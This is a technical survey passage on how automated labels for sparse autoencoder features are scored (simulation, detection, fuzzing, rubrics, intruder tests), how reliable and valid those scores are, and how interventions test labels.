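In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

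$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here *a*ₜ is the real activation at token *t*, *s*ₜ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict the feature's activation on every token. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and says whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and says whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 texts per feature, would cost at least $3,600 by simulation, compared with $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing.

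The same label can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues report that a label for verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The scorer could tell that a marked "is" fitted the label, but so many texts contain such a verb that the label did little to help it identify the texts that activate the feature. A label for web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it is easy to recognize a marked link but hard to predict which parts of a link will activate the feature. Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores.

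In rubric scoring, a model or a person sees the label next to a text with the active tokens highlighted and rates the fit on a written scale, such as the 0–3 scale that Templeton and colleagues used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The rater already knows where the feature is active and makes no prediction, so no one can prove a rating wrong by checking it against the activations.

### One feature through detection

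In July 2024, EleutherAI tested detection with 50 activating texts and 20 random texts per feature. With such unequal numbers, a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts rejected}}{\text{all other texts}}\right)$$

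A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5 on this measure.

One of EleutherAI's examples is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 30 of its 50 activating texts contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop", and the scorer applies every label perfectly. The table compares three labels, first with 20 random texts, none of which contain "stop", and then with 20 texts that contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop". The counts are invented.

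| Label | Activating texts accepted | Random texts rejected | Balanced accuracy | "Stop" texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |
| "Stop" | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 30 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 0.8 | 20 of 20 | 0.8 |

The overly broad label gets a perfect score when the inactive texts are random, but does no better than guessing when they are harder. The overly narrow label does not get a perfect score with random texts. Whoever chooses the inactive texts therefore decides how much an overly broad label lowers the score. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. both mainly used random texts and suggested drawing harder ones from similar features.

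EleutherAI scored fuzzing in the same way, with 50 texts marked correctly and 20 with marks on random inactive tokens. Llama 3 70B missed almost all of the wrong marks, so a good fuzzing score from these early tests is weak evidence that a label was precise.

### Preferences in the examples and prompts

Designers also influence the label itself, for example by choosing which examples the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that the explainer labeled as the concept of a buffer when it saw only the most strongly activating examples. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it added cushions, "buff" and the television show *Buffy*. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. For a feature about food, the top examples produced a clear label that scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles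 that scored 0.54. On average, labels from the wider sample scored slightly higher, partly because the test also draws equally from each decile of the feature's activations. A test based only on strong activations could well have favored the narrower buffer label.

The solved examples in the prompt also contain judgments. In one, Paulo and colleagues show the explainer three texts with idioms such as "over the moon", followed by the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Many people would have written only "common idioms". A model that imitates this answer may mention tone whether or not the feature depends on it. The label for linking verbs, for example, ends by mentioning a formal or descriptive tone.

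The scorer also gets solved examples. One uses a label about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". In the detection answers, a text about a tackle and a guard counts as a match, but one about a defensive end does not. In the fuzzing answers, a mark on "end" in "Defensive end" counts as correct. Whether a defensive end fits the label is debatable, and the two sets of answers are inconsistent about it.

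The written rules in an explainer's prompt can affect whether a feature seems to have one meaning or several. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to keep its label short, not to list possible interpretations, and not to mention uninformative examples. In *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) ask for the simplest account that fits every example. They allow two themes if the examples genuinely split, and tell the explainer to say so if nothing covers them all. Given the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, an explainer with the medical prompt could name both. An explainer with Paulo and colleagues' prompt might look for a phrase that covers both, although the *Buffy* label shows that it sometimes writes a list anyway.

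Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, wrote down their preferences in unusual detail. They were training a model to label features directly from their directions, and needed good labels to train it on. They therefore had another language model judge labels from Neuronpedia against activating examples, under these rules:

- Judge what is specific to the most active token and its immediate context.
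- Give no credit to a label that describes only the whole sentence or its broad topic.
- Give vague labels, such as "words with subsequent context", at most 2 out of 5 for specificity, unless the active tokens share a more concrete role that the label names.
- Accept punctuation, code and function words if they have the same specific role each time.

To qualify for training, a feature had to score at least 4 out of 5 on both the consistency of its examples and the specificity of its label. The label also had to fit at least seven of eight examples.

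These rules suit features that respond to a particular word or phrase. But if a feature is active throughout legal documents, "legal text" may be the best possible label, and the judge would have to mark it down. Templeton and colleagues' scale is more lenient. The label "mathematical text" would probably get 2 out of 3 for the feature that is most active on "the" in mathematics, because it is related to the text around the active word. Under Meng and colleagues' rules, it would probably not count as a match.

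Meng and colleagues were much less strict when they compared their new labels with Neuronpedia's. They told the judge to count two labels as agreeing if one was a subset of the other or if they had a strong direct association. By this standard, "base64" agrees with "base64 that encodes readable text". The best version of their labeler agreed with 52% to 81% of the reference labels, depending on the test set. A judge using the strict rules would presumably have found less agreement.

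In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to compare their new kind of SAE with older ones. GPT-4o reads a feature's top examples, describes the feature in one sentence, and chooses what mainly triggers it: a word or word family, a concept expressed in different words, a contextual pattern, or "Token-level / syntactic / noise". It then scores the feature from 1 to 5, with 5 for a clear pattern with no exceptions, 4 for a pattern with one or two exceptions, and 1 for no discernible pattern.

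The trigger type does not affect the score. A feature active on every comma could score 5 out of 5 and still fall into the same category as noise. Someone who counted only the other three types as meaningful would discard it, while Meng and colleagues could keep it as a good feature. Such differences don't make either rubric wrong, but they mean that a score partly reflects its designers' view of what a feature should be.

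### Labels and predictions from the same examples

The most direct way to compare human and model judgment is to have both interpret the same examples. In EleutherAI's 2024 tests, one of its researchers labeled 35 features from an SAE for GPT-2, while language models labeled 350. Llama 3 70B then scored all the labels. EleutherAI concluded that the human and machine labels were similar, but noted that people do not always write labels to score well on detection and fuzzing, and that labels people consider good might need a different kind of score.

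Paulo and colleagues later repeated the comparison with human labels for 100 features. The table gives the median score for each kind of label.

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

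Human labels scored no better than the larger models' labels on fuzzing or detection, but they scored higher on simulation. The middle half of the human labels scored between 0.32 and 0.39 on simulation, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for both larger models. This may be because people described more exactly which tokens activate a feature, and this precision did not raise scores on the easier tests.

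Both studies involve free labeling, but they compare only the labels' scores. Two labels with different meanings, such as "'the' in mathematics" and "predicts a noun phrase in mathematical text", could get the same score. The results support using a large model to write labels when the aim is to predict activations, but they can't show whether the scores match human judgment, because only a language model judged the labels.

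*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to reduce feature splitting and absorption, and uses GPT-5-mini as the scorer. To check the scorer, three annotators each worked through 30 features from a Gemma 2 model. For each feature, they read the same activating examples as the explainer, wrote their own label, and used it to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. Each annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between human and machine scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

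Unequal class sizes explain little of the high match rate, although they can inflate agreement because two raters who label nearly every text negative will nearly always agree. In the paper's sample test for a feature about round shapes, five of the 15 texts clearly mention something round, and a sixth mentions the eleventh round of a competition. If five in 15 is typical, the annotator's and the model's labels would match by chance on about 56% of texts, and a match rate of 97.3% would give a kappa of 0.94. If only two in 15 texts were positive, kappa would still be 0.88.

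The gap has more to do with what the correlation measures. It compares 30 pairs of scores, each of which is the share of 15 predictions that were correct. A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 mismatches per annotator, and each one moves a feature's score by 1/15, or about 0.07. That is a large change when most scores are close together, as they probably were here, since the two kinds of SAE in the sample averaged about 0.92 in the main evaluation. Suppose that the scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, and that the 12 mismatches affect 12 different features, half of them raising the score and half lowering it. The correlation would then be:

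$$r \approx 1 - \frac{\tfrac{12}{30}\left(\tfrac{1}{15}\right)^2}{2 \times 0.06^2} \approx 0.75$$

A few disagreements are enough to produce a correlation like the one Jin and colleagues found. GPT-5-mini seems a reasonable substitute for these annotators for predicting activations or estimating an average over many features, but it is less reliable for deciding which of two good features is easier to interpret.

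Although the annotators wrote free-form labels, Jin and colleagues compared only their predictions and scores, so the study doesn't show whether people and the model identified the same concept. The annotators' instructions were also nearly identical to the model's prompts, with the same 30-word limit and four sample labels, so some of the agreement may come from following the same rules.

Zeng and colleagues' check has the same limitation. People and GPT-4o scored 100 features using the same rubric, and their scores matched on 91, differed by one point on seven and differed by two points on two. This is good agreement, even allowing for chance. If all the scores had been 4 or 5, in equal numbers, kappa would have been 0.82. The check shows that GPT-4o can judge the consistency of a feature's examples much as these annotators did, but not that people without the rubric would judge features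 the same way.

The evidence on trigger types is much weaker, because Zeng and colleagues compared only the overall share of features in each category. People put 31% of features in the word category, 42% in the concept category, 8% in the contextual category and 19% in the last one, while GPT-4o's shares were 33%, 38%, 6% and 23%. People and GPT-4o could have disagreed on as few as 6 of the 100 features, or on all of them, and still produced these percentages.

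### Checking labels that a model wrote

In label checking, people can judge the labels directly, without a machine scorer in between. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 machine-written labels against a total of 700 texts, with at least five texts per feature. The scale ran from 1, for a label unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that described the activation of the tokens. The team then measured how closely each automated score ranked the labels in the same order as the average human rating:

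| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures how much a label helps a language model predict the text, and embedding compares the label and the text as vectors. Both correlate weakly with human ratings, so they are poor substitutes for them. Fuzzing is useful for separating good labels from bad ones across a large set, but a correlation of 0.69 still allows plenty of disagreement over individual labels. The human scale can also miss flaws in a label because it measures only how well the label fits the text shown to the rater. The label "stop" could get full marks on every example of "don't stop" and "won't stop".

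Bouchacourt and Brison had five medical experts use machine-written labels to predict activations. Their SAE splits up the vectors that a search system uses to represent medical questions and documents. The experts saw labels for 30 features, each with one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on it. Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the real activations and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. All three errors were activations the experts had not expected.

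The 0.81 figure measures agreement between people and the features, not between people and a model. The model that scored the labels had an average correlation of 0.44 with the real activations on texts from the training collection. This doesn't mean the experts were nearly twice as good, because the model's figure covers all the features it scored, while the experts saw only features from the top 60. Averaging five people's ratings also cancels out some of their individual mistakes.

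This test checks labels under favorable conditions. It shows that specialists can use the labels the model scored highest, though with only 30 passages the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 73% to 98%. It can't show whether people would also have rejected the low-scoring labels. That would require a sample with bad labels in it, like the one Liu and colleagues gave their two researchers.

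Labels looked much less accurate in a random sample. Before building their judge, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from an SAE for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They saw no coherent pattern in the top examples for 155 of them. Of the other 45, they considered the Neuronpedia label accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. These are one team's judgments about one SAE, and a more patient reader might have found patterns in some of the 155. Still, it would be a mistake to apply the experts' 90% accuracy to labels in general.

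The team later inspected 50 of the labels its judge had accepted and found that they generally matched their examples. This check can show whether the judge was too lenient, but not whether it rejected good labels.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features without using labels. They argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a short phrase. The rater sees five short texts. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, does not. The active tokens are highlighted in the four texts, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The rater has to pick out the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

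Paulo and Belrose were the human raters. On 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2, their accuracy averaged 65%, rising to 78% for texts with the strongest activations. Average accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same kind of test, and its accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human accuracy. The humans did better than Claude on most features. Paulo and Belrose found this reassuring, because it suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns that people can't see.

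This is higher than the 0.69 for fuzzing, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the earlier study, people rated labels while the scorer judged marked tokens. Here people and the scorer did the same task, which makes it easier for them to agree.

Paulo and Belrose also measured how closely two people agreed, which most of these studies did not. On 40 features, the two raters' accuracies correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each person saw only three to five tests per feature, but they suggest that Claude can agree with a person about as well as another person does, depending on the person.

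In the intruder test, raters pick the text that doesn't belong, without writing or checking a label. The results support using a model to estimate how easily people can recognize a feature's pattern, but they don't show that people and the model recognize the same pattern. Suppose that four texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge and the fifth is about tax law. One rater might be thinking of bridges and another of San Francisco, and both would pick the text about tax law. An intruder about the Brooklyn Bridge would reveal the difference, but the intruders came from texts that activate any of the SAE's other features, so few were likely to be that similar.

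## What changes an automated score besides the feature

A model's scores can match human ratings fairly well across many features and still be unreliable for any one of them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 study by Sinie van der Ben and colleagues, describes a feature from a small language model, Pythia-160M, that got the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" three times, each time with a new random set of activating examples. The label's simulation scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The feature and the label were the same, so something else in the test must have changed the score.

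### Four choices in the same test

The team varied four choices, one at a time:

- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), web pages, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** for each feature, the team took five random sets of ten texts from the 100 that activated it most.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the label.
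- **Wording:** the scorer saw the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Every experiment used Gemini Flash as the scorer and covered roughly 160 to 270 features from Pythia-160M or Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the team used a score called purity, which is high when a feature's strongest activations fall on texts that clearly express the concept in its label.

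To measure how well scores held up, the team used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here σ²between is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and σ²within is the variance of a single feature's scores when the test changes. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and 0 if a feature's score on one draw doesn't help predict its score on the next, in which case an estimate from real data can fall slightly below zero. By the usual convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one under 0.5 is poor. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

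| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Changing the explainer made more difference, although detection scores stayed fairly stable. A new random draw preserved almost nothing of a feature's simulation or purity score, even though it should matter least.

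When the team ranked Pythia's features by simulation score, the top-ten lists for two wordings of the labels shared about seven features. The lists for two draws shared less than one on average, no more than two random selections would. A researcher who selects the ten highest-scoring features, for example to steer a model, might therefore have chosen an almost entirely different set with another draw.

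Some of the low figures reflect this study more than the scores in general. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues found a median of about 0.75 for labels from large models. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, the ICC can be low because the features barely differ, just as Cohen's kappa can be low when nearly every feature passes. Fuzzing, which the team concluded is unreliable, may therefore have been unreliable only in this setup. Detection has a milder version of the same problem. Within a draw, its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, and in the published examples they move in steps of 0.05, so a small change in the scorer's answers could move a feature a long way up or down the ranking.

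### A shift shared by two models

The team writes that average scores stay stable under most changes and hide the instability of single features. For simulation across draws, however, the averages moved a great deal:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| Second | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
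| Third | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| Fourth | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| Fifth | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

The Pythia average varied across a range of 0.65 from draw to draw. If each feature's score had varied independently, the changes would have mostly canceled out over some 240 features, and the average would have moved by only about 0.02. The two models' averages also rose and fell together, although the models have different features. This suggests that something common to both experiments changed between draws, perhaps a random seed that determined which texts the scorer saw or in what order.

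The team blames the texts set aside for testing, which fits this pattern. The simulation prompt may also have contributed, because the paper describes a prediction for every token but the prompt it prints specifies one number per text. A correlation over a few texts is much less stable than one over hundreds of tokens, so the simulation figures may not apply to the original method.

On Pythia, the order of the features changed between draws, in addition to the shared shift in their scores. The team's version of the ICC for draws counts a shift in every feature's score as variation within features. The variance between features within a draw was about 0.072, and the variance between the five draws' averages was 0.057. If the features had kept their order perfectly, the ICC would have been about 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.057), or 0.56, but it was close to zero.

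### Pipeline and architecture

The team also compared three SAE designs while holding the rest of the test fixed. On Pythia, their average simulation scores were 0.602, 0.682 and 0.756, a much smaller range than across draws. The team then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. For simulation on Pythia, it attributed 50% to the draw, 38% to the corpus, 5% to the explainer, 4% to the wording and 2% to the SAE design. The SAE design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

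These percentages add up to about 100 with no share for differences between features, so they show only how the five choices compare with one another. They also depend on how widely the team varied each choice. Switching from Wikipedia to computer code is a big change, while the three SAEs were all established designs for the same layer. The results are a good reason not to compare scores from papers that used different texts, but they don't show that SAE design is unimportant.

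Some of the corpus effect probably reflects real differences in what a feature means in each corpus. One Pythia feature got labels about bacteria, diseases and infections on the first three corpora, and about computer viruses on GitHub. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.694 and 0.881. The feature may well respond to both kinds of virus. If so, each label describes the part of its meaning that occurs in that corpus, much as the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons depended on the collection. But the team reports that rankings also changed between the Pile and a collection of web pages. Both are general text, so a difference in meaning is less likely to explain that change.

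The study tested whether a score comes out the same again (reliability), not whether it measures interpretability (validity). A score can be reliable without being valid, since an overly broad label such as "base64" could score well on every draw.

### Averages over a thousand features

Researchers who compare SAEs usually report an average over many features, which is much steadier than a single feature's score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. SAEBench's interpretability score comes from a detection test on 1,000 random features. Chanin ran this test five times, with different random seeds, on an SAE with about 65,000 features for a Gemma 2 model. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

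Chanin calculates that with one run per SAE, a difference of less than 0.016 between two SAEs' scores means little. Scores for three other SAEs, from three model families, were about as noisy. An SAE's average score can be this stable even when single features' scores are unstable, because averaging reduces the noise. If single features' scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the average over 1,000 random features would have a standard deviation of about 0.13/√1000, or 0.004.

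A steady average score can still be little help in choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, a design that nests smaller SAEs inside larger ones, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants better than chance, and the interpretability score was not one of them. Results varied too much between random starts and between stages of training.

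Chanin was able to check some of the other measures against artificial data with known features, to see whether better SAEs scored higher. The interpretability score can't be checked this way, because artificial features are random directions with no meaning for a label to describe. So how well the score tracks SAE quality remains untested, even in a simplified setting.

### Passing the test without the label

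The way a test presents its texts can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. In each test, a language model judged whether the marked tokens in about 25 short texts fitted a label. Chen found that a simple rule could outperform the model without using the label or the wording of the texts.

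The rule works because of how the software prepares the texts. It cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the one with the highest activation, so that token is usually the ninth. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest. A text that doesn't activate the feature has no such tokens, so the software uses a random number generator to choose which ones to mark. It resets the generator each time, so the marks always land in the same positions.

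Suppose that a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". These four texts are invented, and each word counts as one token:

| Text, with marked tokens in bold | Marked positions | Does it activate the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| She shouted at the boys and said don't **stop** now because we are nearly at the top | 9 | Yes |
| The rain has lasted all week and won't **stop** until Sunday according to the man on television | 9 | Yes |
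| Prices of **wheat** rose sharply **last** spring after a dry winter **ruined** crops in **much** of Europe | 3, 6, 12, 15 | No |
| The museum **opens** at ten **and** visitors can leave coats in **the** small room **behind** the desk | 3, 6, 12, 15 | No |

Someone who answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked gets all four right. Over 1,001 stored tests, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that took them. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks, reached 0.969 because the software puts an average of 3.6 marks on texts that don't activate the feature and 1.9 on texts that do.

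Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on the inactive texts had been in truly random positions, about one in five of those texts would have had its ninth token marked. The first rule would then have scored 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer have been statistically clear. This uncertainty doesn't affect the second rule, which doesn't depend on positions.

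Other tests have different giveaways. Neuronpedia's newer tests for a Gemma 2 model use longer texts where the peak can be anywhere, so the first rule is barely better than guessing. The second rule still reached 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though only on 27 tests of 12 features. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in texts that don't activate the feature. It also takes 10 of its 50 test examples from those already shown to the explainer. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so neither rule applies.

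### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

A shortcut matters less if the scoring models don't use it. For the first 50 features on Neuronpedia, Chen looked for texts where the ninth-token rule, which accepts a text if its ninth token is marked, gives the wrong answer. Chen found only 16 for each of three language models. Eleven were activating texts with the ninth token unmarked, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10. The other five did not activate the feature but had the ninth token marked, and all three models correctly rejected every one. The models seem to have judged the words rather than applied the rule, but there are too few cases to be sure. It is harder to rule out that they counted the marks. They tended to do better on features where counting marks works well, which could mean that they used the count, or only that these features are easier.

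Chen also tested whether the way texts are cut changes which features score highest. Jev, a commercial model, predicted activations for 49 features, once on Neuronpedia's texts and once on new texts cut at random points. Its average simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the new ones, but the feature rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.732. When Chen gave Jev the wrong labels on the new texts, its score dropped to 0.013, so its predictions depended on the labels.

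Before the analysis, Chen set a criterion for concluding that the cut had distorted the ranking, and the results didn't meet it. This is only mildly reassuring, because in trials with made-up scores the criterion didn't detect a distortion until the position of the peak accounted for about 60% of the score. The two sets of texts also differed in length and in their share of activating texts, so the fall in the average can't be attributed to the cut alone.

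The shortcut is a bigger problem for scorers trained on such texts. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict where features are active, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without labels scored 0.438. Most of the first score was therefore available without labels, so reporting it alone would exaggerate how well the model had learned to understand them. Chen therefore recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

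### Features of random networks

When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights, many of the SAE's features activated on a single token and were easy to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated scores would detect such features. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

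The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smaller models. This fits an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite, in which Bricken and colleagues' automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. An automated score may therefore be a better check on small models than on large ones.

A language model normally starts by turning each token into a fixed vector, so "file" enters the network in the same form every time. When Heap and colleagues replaced this vector in the trained model with new random numbers at each occurrence of a token, scores fell almost to chance. This helps explain the overlap, because a network with random weights still processes the same token in a similar way each time, and an SAE can pick that up.

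This comparison is also relevant to Chen's shortcut. Heap and colleagues based their tests on EleutherAI's software, which presumably marked these texts the same way as the others. If the scorer had been relying on the marks, it should have done well here too.

A high score is not evidence that a model has learned something, because the labels for a random network's features may also be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers tended to activate on a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still activated on only one or a few. The team says this is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is.

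Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can find more in trained models than in random ones, citing work on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained networks. They suggest that language differs from chess because a particular concept usually appears in only a small share of text, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. An SAE is trained to find components that are seldom active, so in language it may find meaningful ones even in a random network.

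Chanin tried the opposite control, keeping the trained model and giving the SAE random weights. With about the same number of features active at once, the random SAE scored 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the real one. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.01, so the score clearly distinguishes the two. But 0.694 is high for random directions, and a reader who saw it alone might mistake it for a mediocre SAE's score. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on this kind of score. A random SAE's score probably depends on how it is built.

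### A score for half of a feature

In another control, Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions but left the encoder unchanged. Each feature was then active on the same texts as before but had another feature's direction. A feature for Arabic script, for example, might now add the direction for legal citations. The SAE could no longer reconstruct the model's activity, yet its interpretability score was still 0.790, because neither the explainer nor the scorer is given any information about a feature's effect on the model's output. On a test of whether features can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others, the score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

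### What more runs can fix

Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces noise. If one draw has a given ICC, the reliability of an average over *n* independent draws is:

$$R_n = \frac{n \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (n-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For detection on Pythia, the ICC across draws was 0.178, and reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take 14 draws. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.071, it would take 40. That many draws would be practical for a few important features but not for millions. For simulation, the ICC estimates were below zero, so the formula can't be used to find a sufficient number of draws, and it would make more sense to find out first why the averages shifted.

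The small differences between Chanin's repeated runs are measurement noise, as is much of the reordering of features from one draw to the next. The other results come from conventions built into the tests, so repeating the tests wouldn't remove them. In every run, a shuffled decoder would keep its score, a feature for the word "file" in a random network would do well, and a test that centers its texts on the peak would reveal where the peak is. The first two results follow from a decision to call a feature interpretable if a label predicts where it is active. People can reasonably disagree with that decision, but the third result is a flaw in the test.

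The choice of corpus can involve both noise and convention. Averaging over several samples of web pages would make a score more reliable. Averaging over Wikipedia and GitHub would also make it steadier, but would hide that the virus feature needed a different label in each.

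## Testing labels by intervening on the model

Researchers test a label by changing one feature while the model is running and seeing whether the model then behaves as the label suggests. This checks the feature's effect on the model's output, which the usual automated scores do not measure.

### Ablation and steering

In ablation, a researcher removes a feature's contribution to the activation vector. In steering, they strengthen or weaken the feature, often by holding it at a chosen value. The calculation is the same:

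$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *c* is the activation the researcher wants feature *i* to have, and ablation sets *c* to zero. Suppose the activation vector is (1.3, 1.7) and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 2. Ablating the feature leaves (0.1, 0.1). Setting its activation to 10 gives (6.1, 8.1), which is so much longer than the original vector that later layers may respond in ways they never would to ordinary text.

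Interventions can catch labeling mistakes that reading more examples would miss. A direction's top examples sometimes share a theme by accident, as they did for random directions in BERT, and a label written from them will describe that theme. But amplifying the direction is unlikely to make the model write about the theme.

A label can also fail the test even if it describes the input correctly. Turning up A/0/341, the feature for "the" in mathematical text, should produce more mathematical nouns, not more instances of "the". Ablating a feature may also change little because other features carry the same information.

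Interventions require more judgment for some labels than for others. If the label names a token, a researcher can measure how the token's probability changes without reading any generated text. If the label is "regret and sadness", someone has to choose the prompts and the steering strength, then decide whether the steered text is sadder than the original.

### Neurons with high scores and little effect

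An early test of this kind examined neurons rather than SAE features. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL as part of OpenAI's project. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6%) whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The team also collected text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the sentences that fit their labels, and only 50% of the text that activated them fit the labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and on a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

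The simulation score missed such errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five of them random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that five random texts include one is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The label would therefore keep a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

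For the causal test, the team grouped neurons whose labels named the same concept, such as numbers or locations, and swapped their values between prompts. If a group of neurons represents the year, giving those neurons the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than random ones. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random, but far worse than those chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words.

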